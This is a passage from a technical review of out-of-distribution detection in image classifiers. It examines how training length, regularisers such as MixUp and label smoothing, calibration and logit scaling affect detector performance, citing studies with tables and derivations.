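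It is also unclear what this miss rate measures. The paper defines it as the false negative rate at a 95% false positive rate, with outliers as the positives. At that rate, a supervisor would reject 95% of ID images, and even random guessing would miss only 5% of outliers. Miss rates between 55% and 80% must therefore come from another threshold, which the paper does not identify. Another of its measures, the share of outliers caught at a 5% false alarm rate, is exactly zero in three of the twelve combinations of trained network and supervisor. All three have an AUROC above 80%, so perhaps many ID images shared the most extreme anomaly score.

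Henriksson and colleagues cite falling coverage as the other sign of deterioration. But the version of coverage they used penalises accurate classifiers, so it can fall for that reason alone. Its variation of up to 5 points between epochs with similar accuracy is more telling.

### Checkpoints with almost the same accuracy

Henriksson and colleagues examined such variation more closely in their extended study. They trained VGG16, a 121-layer DenseNet and two Wide ResNets with 28 and 40 layers (WRN-28 and WRN-40) on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. All four networks had the same training settings, including a learning rate that dropped tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. The researchers saved each network every tenth epoch and at its best epoch, for a total of 21 checkpoints per network. They added ODIN as a third supervisor and tested all three supervisors on 10,000 images each from Tiny ImageNet,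 the SVHN collection of house numbers, and Gaussian noise.

On Tiny ImageNet, AUROC again rose roughly in line with accuracy. The relationship was looser on SVHN, where the worst AUROC at each level of accuracy improved as accuracy rose, but the results did not form a clear line. On noise, the results were scattered.

Many of the most accurate checkpoints differed in accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, but their AUROC varied by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on SVHN. Each set had 10,000 images, so sampling error should be well under one point and cannot explain these differences. Nothing in the training record indicated which checkpoints would make good detectors.

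These figures are easy to misread as the effect of a few more epochs on a single network. The clusters of checkpoints include all four architectures and all three supervisors, and Henriksson and colleagues note that some of the variation seems to follow the architecture. AUROC values for the most accurate version of each network show how large that part can be:

| Network | Supervisor | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Noise |
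|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ODIN | 87.4% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| | OpenMax | 84.8% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| | Confidence | 86.7% | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| VGG16 | ODIN | 86.5% | 88.2% | 5.5% |
| | OpenMax | 83.5% | 85.4% | 6.0% |
| | Confidence | 84.9% | 89.3% | 33.0% |
| WRN-28 | ODIN | 89.1% | 83.5% | 99.8% |
| | OpenMax | 87.5% | 84.4% | 95.6% |
| | Confidence | 87.6% | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| WRN-40 | ODIN | 87.8% | 89.4% | 83.5% |
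| | OpenMax | 85.4% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| | Confidence | 86.5% | 89.5% | 83.8% |

With ODIN on SVHN, the gap in detection performance between DenseNet and WRN-28 is almost 14 points, although WRN-28 is the slightly more accurate classifier. Much of the 20-point spread may therefore come from differences between architectures. The spread is still evidence against using accuracy as a guide to detector quality, but it is weaker evidence that detection varies sharply between checkpoints of a single run.

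VGG16's results on noise are far worse than chance. An AUROC of 5.5% means that ODIN scored random noise as more familiar than a real CIFAR-10 photograph in about 94% of pairs. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this to the noise stimulating the network more strongly than the training images did. Neighbouring pixels differ far more in such noise than in a photograph, which apparently led VGG16 to produce large class scores. The failure was worst at later epochs and did not occur while VGG16's accuracy was between 85% and 92%.

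### Whether overfitting caused the decline

Henriksson and colleagues attribute VGG16's trouble with noise to overfitting, as they did the extra misses in their first study. The timing is consistent with this explanation. In the first study, test performance got worse only after the variable learning rate dropped at epoch 100, which they take as the start of overfitting. The extended study reports a period of overfitting at about the same epochs in all four networks. If the overfitted network is more confident about unfamiliar images, the supervisor will miss some outliers it used to catch.

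DenseNet and the two Wide ResNets also overfitted, at about the same time and under the same settings, but they still separated noise from photographs with AUROCs between 83.5% and 99.8%. Overfitting therefore cannot be a sufficient explanation for VGG16's failure, though it may have combined with something particular to that architecture.

In the first study, Henriksson and colleagues give a second reason for the extra misses. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet share some classes, so a network that becomes better at recognising cats also becomes more confident about the cats in Tiny ImageNet, and the evaluation counts each of those as a missed outlier. The miss rate could therefore rise because the classifier was improving.

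A little overlap goes a long way with the extended study's reversed FPR95, the share of ID images rejected along with 95% of outliers. Suppose a share $q$ of the outliers is indistinguishable from ID images and the supervisor is otherwise perfect. To reject 95% of the outliers, it must reject some of the indistinguishable ones, and it rejects the same proportion of ID images along with them:

$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{q - 0.05}{q} \qquad \text{for } q > 0.05$$

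On Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 was at least 37% for every checkpoint and supervisor. The formula gives 37% when $q$ is about 8%, so an overlap equivalent to 16 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes would be enough to produce this minimum.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by dividing the outliers into those that share a class with CIFAR-10 and those that do not. Misses should rise only in the first group if overlap is responsible, but in both if the cause is general overconfidence. The labels for this already exist. In *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Mariani, Klomp and colleagues used them to score the two groups separately on a variety of networks, and found that networks better at rejecting one group were generally better at rejecting the other. They concluded that detectors rely mostly on the general appearance of images and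 largely ignore class. This suggests that detectors can sometimes distinguish a photograph of a cat in another dataset from a CIFAR-10 cat, which makes the overlap explanation less certain. But nobody has reported this comparison for the checkpoints in the Henriksson studies.

Outdated settings may also explain some of the variation in AUROC between checkpoints. In the first study, Henriksson and colleagues tried about 1,000 combinations of OpenMax settings at one epoch and used the best at every other epoch. In the extended study, they searched for settings once per network for both ODIN and OpenMax. Some checkpoints could look like bad detectors only because the settings suited a different checkpoint. They point out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because confidence has no settings to tune and its AUROC varied too.

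The learning rate is a further complication, because the signs of overfitting appeared when it dropped, and a lower rate changes how a network converges even if it doesn't overfit. Mariani and colleagues found that lowering the rate in sudden drops gave poor detection for the accuracy achieved, compared with their default of lowering it smoothly. The extended Henriksson study used sudden drops throughout.

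Neither study includes a control that isolates overfitting. Such a control could continue training from a single checkpoint under the same schedule, once on the original training images and once with enough new ones to prevent overfitting. The inference that overfitting harms detection would be much stronger if the supervisor got worse only in the first case, when tested on outliers that share no classes with the training data. The two studies show that detection can deteriorate or fluctuate while accuracy holds up, and it is a reasonable conjecture that overfitting plays a role.

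### Why accurate classifiers often make good detectors

The argument for using accuracy as a guide is stronger when comparing different networks. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition: a Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?*, studied the closely related task of rejecting classes absent from training. According to Krumpl and colleagues, they found a significant correlation between accuracy on the known classes and success at rejecting unknown ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, found a similar correlation across a range of pretrained networks with confidence as the detector. This comparison matters to an engineer who downloads one of many available networks and uses the simplest detector, because it makes little difference to them whether accuracy causes good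 detection or merely accompanies it.

There is also a good reason to expect the correlation. A classifier tends to have low confidence in the images it gets wrong, and a detector that uses confidence tends to mistake those images for outliers. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{correct}}$ the AUROC when only correctly classified ID images count, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC when only misclassified ones do. Since a random ID image is correctly classified with probability $a$,

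$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

If $A_{\text{correct}}$ is higher than $A_{\text{wrong}}$, moving images from the misclassified group to the correctly classified group raises the overall AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues measured both quantities for 21 detectors. The last column below shows how much AUROC would rise with 10 more points of accuracy if neither quantity changed. The GRAM detector checks whether the correlations between features at several depths stay within the range found on training images.

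| Detector | AUROC, correct ID images | AUROC, misclassified ID images | Gain from 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.72% | 67.70% | 2.3 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13% | 83.96% | 0.5 points |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 0.0 points |

Higher accuracy should therefore improve detection by confidence considerably and detection by GRAM hardly at all. In practice, however, $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ vary between networks. Images that a better network has only just learned to classify may keep rather low scores, which would make the gain smaller than estimated.

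The formula also explains why checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy can have very different AUROCs. If $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ stay fixed, a 0.1-point change in accuracy changes AUROC by at most 0.1 points, even when $A_{\text{correct}}$ is 100% and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is zero. A 10-point difference in AUROC has to come from a change in how the network scores images within each group, which accuracy does not measure.

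Krumpl and colleagues object that these earlier comparisons varied the architecture along with the accuracy. A larger network may both classify better and give the detector better features, in which case raising accuracy by other means might not help the detector. They also object that the comparisons used confidence or only a few basic detectors. This matters because, according to the formula, confidence is one of the scores that should benefit most from accuracy. *Dissecting out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) even reported a negative correlation between accuracy and detection performance in large-scale tests, though Krumpl and colleagues describe the set of models tested as narrow.

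### Changing one training setting at a time

Mariani and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, training a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and then retraining it with one change at a time. Some changes were to the training images, such as blurring them, shifting their colours or replacing a random rectangle with random pixel values. Others were to the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the loss. They used two detectors, confidence and a version of the Mahalanobis score that averages over layers and needs no OOD images for tuning.

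Accuracy and average AUROC had a fairly strong but not very consistent correlation. MixUp, a method that trains the network on blends of two images, raised accuracy but made confidence a worse detector than it was on the default network. Removing weight decay also led to worse detection than in other networks with similar accuracy.

A simple rule that less overfitting means better detection cannot explain both of these results. Weight decay is meant to limit overfitting, so the network trained without it is the closest in the study to a deliberately overfitted one. Its poor detection fits the idea that overfitting does damage that accuracy does not reveal. But MixUp is also a regulariser, and adding it harmed detection too.

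The effect of random erasing, which replaces a rectangle of the image with random pixel values, depended on the training data and the detector. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, it improved confidence as a detector for all six OOD sets, raising AUROC on SVHN from 94.7% to 97.1%. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC also rose on SVHN, from 96.6% to 98.7%, but fell from 89.5% to 89.1% on Tiny ImageNet. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 84.0% to 89.4% on SVHN but fell from 75.3% to 62.8% on CIFAR-10.

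Mariani and colleagues suggest that erasing parts of each image forces the network to learn less obvious features, which can help distinguish the training classes from everything else. With 100 varied classes, however, the network may learn so many features that OOD images contain them too. They offer the same explanation for MixUp. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a richer set of features can account for either improvement or deterioration. They acknowledge this and leave it to future work to define the difference between discriminative and inclusive feature sets.

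How researchers prepare the OOD images also affects benchmark results. They have to shrink Tiny ImageNet photographs from 64 pixels wide to 32 to match CIFAR images. Mariani and colleagues found that some methods of shrinking left visible noise, which made the Mahalanobis score look much better and affected confidence less. A training recipe that makes features more sensitive to such noise could improve a benchmark result without making the detector any better at recognising unfamiliar objects.

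### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a far larger scale, using 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, all trained on ImageNet. The versions came from ordinary training, various image augmentations, self-supervised or contrastive pretraining, modern high-accuracy recipes and adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. One version used fixed random filters. None of the recipes aimed to improve OOD detection.

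They tested 21 detectors on eight OOD sets in four categories: near, far, "extreme" (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing), and synthetic (images that imitate faults such as a failing sensor). They retuned detectors with adjustable settings for each network, using separate ID and OOD images. Stale settings, a possible explanation in the Henriksson studies, are therefore unlikely to account for their results.

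Spearman's correlation was used to compare the networks' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by AUROC. It is 1 if the more accurate network always has the higher AUROC and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.38 up to the 76.19% accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, −0.08 above that point, and 0.04 over the whole range. On average, detection improved with accuracy up to the ordinary network and then declined slightly. FPR95 showed the same pattern.

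Most of the networks below 76.19% accuracy came from adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and also compresses the differences between logits. Stronger adversarial training does more of both, so the rise in AUROC mainly reflects milder adversarial training and is poor evidence about ordinary networks at different stages of training. The decline in AUROC is very weak, with a correlation of −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues report p-values far below 0.001 for all three correlations, but 56 separate points could not produce such a value for a correlation of 0.04. The calculation must count each combination of network, detector and OOD set as an observation. Many of those observations share a network, so they are not independent, and the p-values are too small.

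The differences between individual recipes are much more striking than the average trend. These are some of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets:

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with attack strength set to zero, which amounts to ordinary training | 75.90% | 88.9% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 89.5% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.1% |
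| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.7% |
| RandAugment | 77.65% | 88.8% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.7% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.3% |

Networks trained with MixUp and AugMix were within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy but 5.6 points apart in AUROC. Those trained with A1 and A1h, two recipes from the timm library, differed by 0.01 points in accuracy and 9 points in AUROC. These comparisons use one architecture and average over many detectors, so they are cleaner examples than the clusters in the extended Henriksson study. The most accurate of the 56 networks, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, had one of the lowest mean AUROCs.

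Longer training alone had modest effects. With MoCo v3, a self-supervised pretraining method, accuracy rose from 69.0% at 100 epochs to 72.8% at 300 and 74.6% at 1,000, while mean AUROC rose from 84.1% to 85.3% and 85.6%. With PixMix, an augmentation method, accuracy rose from 77.4% at 90 epochs to 78.2% at 180, while AUROC fell from 88.1% to 87.3%. None of these networks had passed its peak accuracy, so neither comparison tests overtraining, where training continues until the classifier gets worse.

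Krumpl and colleagues then used an analysis of variance to divide the total variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The category of OOD images accounted for 34% of it, the choice of network for 10%, the choice of detector for 7%, and the interaction between network and detector for 21%. When they left out the near-OOD sets, on which every detector performs poorly, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

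An interaction means that the best detector depends on the network. In one comparison on the ordinary ResNet-50, ReAct, which cuts off unusually high activations before computing a score, had an FPR95 of 16.8%, against 30.6% for the maximum logit. On the TorchVision 2 network, ReAct's FPR95 was 88.6% and the maximum logit's was 77.5%. A researcher who tested only the first network would choose ReAct, even though the maximum logit does better on the second.

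Calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, was no better a guide to detector quality. Calibration error correlated at −0.17 with AUROC, almost entirely because of the adversarially trained networks. The study deliberately used only one architecture, which limits how far these results extend, although Krumpl and colleagues report that a preliminary test on vision transformers supports the main findings.

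### How a regulariser can raise accuracy and harm a detector

MixUp creates a new training example from two existing ones, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, where $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend that is 60% cat and 40% dog gets a target of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to the area each image covers. Both methods make it harder for a network to memorise individual images and raised accuracy in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues.

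They compared the penultimate activations of the ordinary, MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 networks, in that order, and found them progressively more compressed. The features became less spread out and their vectors shorter. The participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the features really use, also fell with MixUp. If $\lambda_i$ now stands for the variance of the features along their $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is

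$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The measure equals 10 if the features vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, and 1 if they vary in only one direction. The share of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times higher in the TorchVision 2 network than in the ordinary network.

Shorter feature vectors harm a detector when ID images lose more of their score than OOD images do. If every vector instead shrank by half, the logits would shrink in proportion, apart from the constants that the final layer adds, and the maximum logit would rank images much as before. Krumpl and colleagues observed the uneven loss in the maximum logit. Its values became more tightly bunched, the overlap between ID and OOD images grew, and its FPR95 rose from 30.6% for the ordinary network to 57.7% with MixUp and 70.9% with CutMix.

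Training on blended images discourages a network from producing a very high score for any one class. It also routinely exposes the network to inputs with traces of several classes, and an unfamiliar photograph may well look like one of these. Classification accuracy does not fall as long as the correct class still scores highest. But a detector that relies on the gap between the highest score and the others loses some of the contrast between a clear member of one class and an input that slightly resembles several.

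The other augmentations in the comparison partly support this account. AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix alter an image but leave it with a single label. They raised accuracy about as much as MixUp did, and mean AUROC stayed between 88.8% and 89.7%. RegMixup, which trains on both mixed and unmixed images, had a mean AUROC of 88.1%. The problem therefore seems to come from training mainly on divided labels, not from augmentation itself. However, these networks came from different projects and may differ in other settings.

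Label smoothing limits the scores more directly, by ending the incentive to keep raising the logit of the correct class. It takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. The loss is then lowest when the correct class leads each of the others by a definite amount:

$$f_{\text{correct}} - f_{\text{other}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

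For 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the label-smoothing loss is lowest when the correct class's logit leads the others by about 9.1, and a larger lead is penalised. Suppose that without smoothing, two ID images would have leads of 12 and 16, and an OOD image a lead of 8. If smoothing lowers both ID leads to about 9 and leaves the OOD lead at 8, the ID images still rank above the OOD image, but small variations between images can now reverse that order. The loss does not guarantee that OOD scores fall by as much as ID scores, since the network never trains on OOD images. This argument shows only what could happen. Krumpl and colleagues tested label smoothing as part of the TorchVision 2 recipe, together with MixUp, CutMix, stronger augmentation and averaging of the weights over training, so how much of the damage came from label smoothing is unknown.

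MixUp and CutMix also removed the advantage that correctly classified images usually have. On networks trained with them, detectors separated correctly classified and misclassified ID images from outliers about equally well. $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ in the earlier formula are then nearly equal, so the accuracy gained from these recipes no longer raises AUROC by itself.

The newer training recipes harm some detectors more than others. ReAct relies on a pattern observed in ordinary networks, where the average activation is nearly constant for ID images but lower and more variable for OOD images. The newer recipes change that pattern, so when ReAct cuts off high activations, it no longer removes mainly those that mislead the score. SCALE, which rescales activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank over the 56 networks (5.15 out of 21), but its performance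 varied widely between networks. GRAM followed closely at 6.54, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the ordinary network. For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours and GRAM. They advise testing other detectors on the specific network that will be used.

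## Confidence: how continued training raises it, and when that harms detection

The training loss causes ordinary training to keep increasing the correct class's lead over the others for as long as it runs, so an overtrained network ends up extremely confident. MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing all discourage very large leads. The rise in confidence harms detection only under certain conditions, though many researchers have taken extreme confidence as a reason to distrust an overtrained network's detector.

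### Why training keeps raising confidence

For an image whose correct class is $c$, the softmax formula turns the log loss (or cross-entropy) $L = -\log p_c$ into

$$L = -f_c + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the first is correct. The gradient is then (−0.10, 0.07, 0.03). Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises the first and lowers the other two, even though the network already classifies the image correctly. The gradient never reaches zero with finite logits, but it does shrink, to −0.01 for the correct class at a probability of 0.99, so the growth slows down without stopping.

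A network can raise all these probabilities at once by multiplying every logit by a factor $s$ greater than 1, for example through larger weights in the final layer. The loss changes with $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j f_j - f_c$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a factor that scales the logits is the probability-weighted average of the logits minus the correct logit. This is negative whenever the correct logit is the largest, so once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers its training loss.

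Training errors limit this growth. If there are two classes and the gap $m$ between the larger and smaller logit is the same for every image, a network that gets 99% of its training images right has the lowest average loss at $m = \log 99 \approx 4.6$, where its confidence is 0.99. At 100% training accuracy, a larger gap always lowers the loss. But if the same network gets only 90% of new images right, the best gap for those images is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, where confidence is 0.90. In this simple case, training matches confidence to accuracy on the training images, so the generalisation gap makes the network overconfident on new ones. In real networks, weight decay and the end of training keep the logits finite.

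Every input passes through the same final layer, so larger weights there also raise confidence on images that the network has never seen, whether ID or OOD. If $m_j$ is the top class's lead over rival $j$, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-s\,m_j}}$$

This rises with $s$ for every input except those where all the classes are tied. Real training also changes the earlier layers, for instance when the network fits atypical examples, and these changes may not scale all the logits by the same factor.

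### From overconfidence to a failed detector

The usual argument against overfitted networks goes like this:

1. A network that has fitted its training data keeps growing more confident about it.
2. The extra confidence extends to OOD inputs.
3. A detector based on confidence accepts inputs that have high confidence.
4. The detector therefore accepts OOD inputs that it should reject.

Higher confidence on OOD inputs does not by itself show that detection has become worse, because the network has also become more confident about ID inputs. That conclusion also requires that either nobody reset the threshold or confidence rose unevenly enough to place more OOD inputs above ID ones.

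In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) treat overconfidence as the same thing as failing to distinguish ID from OOD inputs. A little later they write, more accurately, that confidence detectors fail if the classifier does not separate its confidence on the two groups well enough.

OOD confidence alone can be misleading as a guide to detection, as results in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) show. On photographs of house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the CIFAR-100 network. The CIFAR-10 network was still the better detector, with an AUROC of 85.0% against 71.0%, and it was also far more confident about its own test images, at 0.95 against 0.75. The two networks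 had different tasks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence.

### What scaling does to the ranking

Suppose overtraining only multiplied all the logits by 4. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between their logits, and a larger gap gives higher confidence at any scale, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC would not change. But a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, which rejected any input with a gap below 2.2 before the scaling, would now reject only those whose original gap was below 0.55.

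With more classes the ranking can change as well. Consider two inputs to a ten-class network:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the top class | 2.5 over all nine rivals | 1.5 over one rival, very large over the rest |
| Confidence | 0.575 | 0.818 |
| Confidence with logits multiplied by 4 | 0.9996 | 0.9975 |

Input B has the higher confidence at first, and both inputs fall below a threshold of 0.9. After the scaling, A has the higher confidence and both inputs exceed the threshold. The order flips once the factor passes $\log 9$, or about 2.2. At the original scale, A's nine rival classes together hold a substantial share of the probability, although none of them is very close. At a larger scale, the closest rival affects confidence much more than the others do, so the ranking of inputs by confidence depends increasingly on the gap between their two largest logits.

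The scaling has made the detector worse if A is the OOD input and better if B is. The algebra gives no reason to expect one case more often than the other, so when overtraining changes the ranking this way, we need an experiment to find out whether detection got worse.

Other detectors respond differently to the same change. The maximum logit becomes four times larger for every input, so its AUROC is unchanged but its old threshold no longer works. A change confined to the final layer does not affect Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores.

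Very large logits also cause a rounding problem. In 32-bit precision, confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the top class's logit leads by more than about 17. The detector can't rank inputs above that point unless it works with logits or logarithms instead.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

In a well-calibrated network, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ test images into bins $B_m$ by confidence, and average the difference between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

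$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\right|$$

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.85% for LeNet, an old five-layer network, and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet, whose average confidence was far above its accuracy. Making ResNets deeper or wider reduced their classification error but increased ECE. Weaker weight decay also increased ECE, and strengthening it kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality, but these results are what one would expect if a network that can fit its training set completely keeps scaling up its logits.

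Their results describe the networks of 2017, but large networks are not necessarily overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that do not use convolutions. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the improvement, which suggests architecture is a major factor.

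ECE measures calibration on ID images only, so a network's calibration does not determine how well its confidence separates ID from OOD inputs. A network that is 80% accurate and gives every input, ID or OOD, a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC as a detector is 0.5. If another network with the same accuracy gives every ID input 0.999 and every OOD input 0.99, its AUROC is 1 even though it is poorly calibrated.

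The simplest way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature $T$, as ODIN does. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out ID images. In the earlier two-class example, training produced a lead of 4.6, but a lead of 2.2 would have matched the accuracy on new images, so $T$ would be about 2.1. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer ResNet, it reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

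Temperature scaling completely reverses uniform scaling. If two checkpoints differ only in the size of their logits, fitting $T$ for each on the same held-out images gives them identical confidences, so one threshold works for both. In the ten-class example, dividing the enlarged logits by 4 restores the original confidences of 0.575 and 0.818 and their order.

Temperature can't always correct for uneven changes in the logits. With two classes, no temperature can change AUROC, for the same reason that scaling can't. With more classes, a temperature can reorder two inputs only if each has some advantage over the other, as A and B do. For example, if an overfitted network gives the top class a lead of 5 over every other class on an OOD input, but a lead of only 4 on an ID input, the OOD input has the higher confidence at every temperature.

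The best temperature for calibration is not necessarily the best for detection. At ODIN's temperature of 1,000, a ten-class network gives almost every input a confidence near 0.1. These confidences are useless as probabilities, but high temperatures helped ODIN separate ID from OOD images.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested temperature scaling on failure prediction, a related ranking problem that uses confidence to separate ID images the network classified correctly from those it got wrong. A temperature fitted on held-out images made failure prediction slightly worse. Even when they chose the best temperature using the test images themselves, which gives the method an unfair advantage, the improvement was negligible. Their experiments included no OOD inputs, so they do not show how temperature scaling affects an OOD detector.

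### Limiting the logits during training

Temperature scaling acts after training has finished. Logit normalisation, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the training loss so that longer logit vectors bring no benefit. It divides the vector of logits $f$ by its length and by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f_c/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/(\tau\|f\|)}}$$

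Multiplying all the logits by 4 also multiplies $\|f\|$ by 4, so the normalised logits and the loss stay the same. The network can now lower its loss only by changing the logits relative to one another, and this can lower it only so far. If the correct class's normalised logit exceeds that of every other class by the same margin, that margin is at most $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}\,/\,\tau$, which is about 10.5 for ten classes and $\tau = 0.1$.

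Logit normalisation therefore removes the mechanism behind the growth in confidence. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wei and colleagues showed it can reduce overconfidence on OOD inputs. It doesn't guarantee this, because the network still trains only on ID images, and an OOD image can produce logits in the same proportions as a typical cat image. It also requires retraining. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by their length after training would discard the differences in overall size that the maximum logit and energy use.

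Lower confidence can also come at the expense of ranking. Zhu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, three times each, with several methods known to improve calibration. One of these is focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with high confidence. This table gives the average AUROC for separating correct from incorrect classifications:

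| Network | Ordinary training | MixUp | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.76% | 86.93% | 81.89% | 90.70% |
| Wide ResNet | 93.24% | 91.18% | 85.30% | 91.86% |
| DenseNet | 92.87% | 91.17% | 84.45% | 92.31% |
| ConvMixer | 92.02% | 90.25% | 86.01% | 91.32% |

For ResNet-110, focal loss reduced ECE from 4.14% to 1.60% and left AUROC almost unchanged. MixUp reduced ECE less, to 2.97%, and lowered AUROC by nearly 4 points. The size of the calibration gain therefore doesn't determine how much ranking changes. Label smoothing harmed ranking the most because it lowered the confidence of correct classifications until many of them fell in the same range as the mistakes.

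The choice of measure matters here too. When the threshold accepted 95% of correct classifications, it also accepted 45.0% of the ordinary ResNet-110's mistakes and 41.2% of the MixUp-trained network's. MixUp therefore helped at this threshold, although comparing AUROC leads to the opposite conclusion.

In their later paper, Zhu and colleagues extended the comparison to methods designed for OOD detection, including logit normalisation, energy and ODIN. Many of these also made failure prediction worse, because they lowered confidence on correctly classified images. A change can therefore improve OOD detection while making the classifier's mistakes harder to detect, so evidence about one task may not hold for the other.

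### Easy images late in training

The best evidence that long training can worsen a confidence ranking comes from failure prediction. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100 for 250 epochs, saving copies along the way. They used the risk–coverage curve to measure how well each copy ranked correct classifications above mistakes. The area under that curve is the average error rate as the confidence threshold varies. Subtracting the smallest area that any ranking could achieve leaves the excess area, which is zero if every mistake ranks below every correct classification.

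Geifman and colleagues split 10,000 held-out images into a high-confidence half and a low-confidence half. On the low-confidence half, the ranking improved until the end of training. On the high-confidence half, it was best around epoch 130 and then deteriorated, and the final network was among the worst. The network had classified the 100 highest-confidence images correctly since about epoch 25, and its confidence in them levelled off around epoch 80. They suggest that later training concentrates on the hard images, whose loss is still large, and disturbs the network's confidence in the easy ones. They say this resembles overfitting.

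The split somewhat exaggerates the pattern. Geifman and colleagues define the confident group by the final network's own confidence, so the final network is especially confident in any mistakes it makes in that group. Earlier copies of the network are not necessarily as confident in their own mistakes there.

A second experiment is more convincing. Geifman and colleagues kept the final network's classifications but took the confidence from copies saved earlier in training, choosing the best copy for each band of confidence. They chose the copies using 70% of the held-out images and tested the choices on the other 30%. The excess area fell by 18% on CIFAR-100, 9% on SVHN, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. Accuracy was identical because the classifications were unchanged, so the earlier copies must have contained ranking information that the final network had lost.

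Averaging the confidence of 30 copies of the network from the last 60% of training worked about as well and needed no extra labelled images. It cut the excess area by 22% on CIFAR-100, though some of that gain may come from averaging itself, which tends to cancel random errors. The method also helped a score based on distances to neighbouring activations, reducing its excess area on CIFAR-10 from 35.1 to 4.7 thousandths. Late deterioration therefore apparently affects other scores as well as softmax confidence.

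Zhu and colleagues report the same kind of decline on several networks and datasets. Failure prediction peaks during training and then gets worse, which they call "reliable overfitting". They propose steering training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In their experiments, this lowered confidence on misclassified images while keeping it high on correctly classified ones, and it also performed well on OOD benchmarks.

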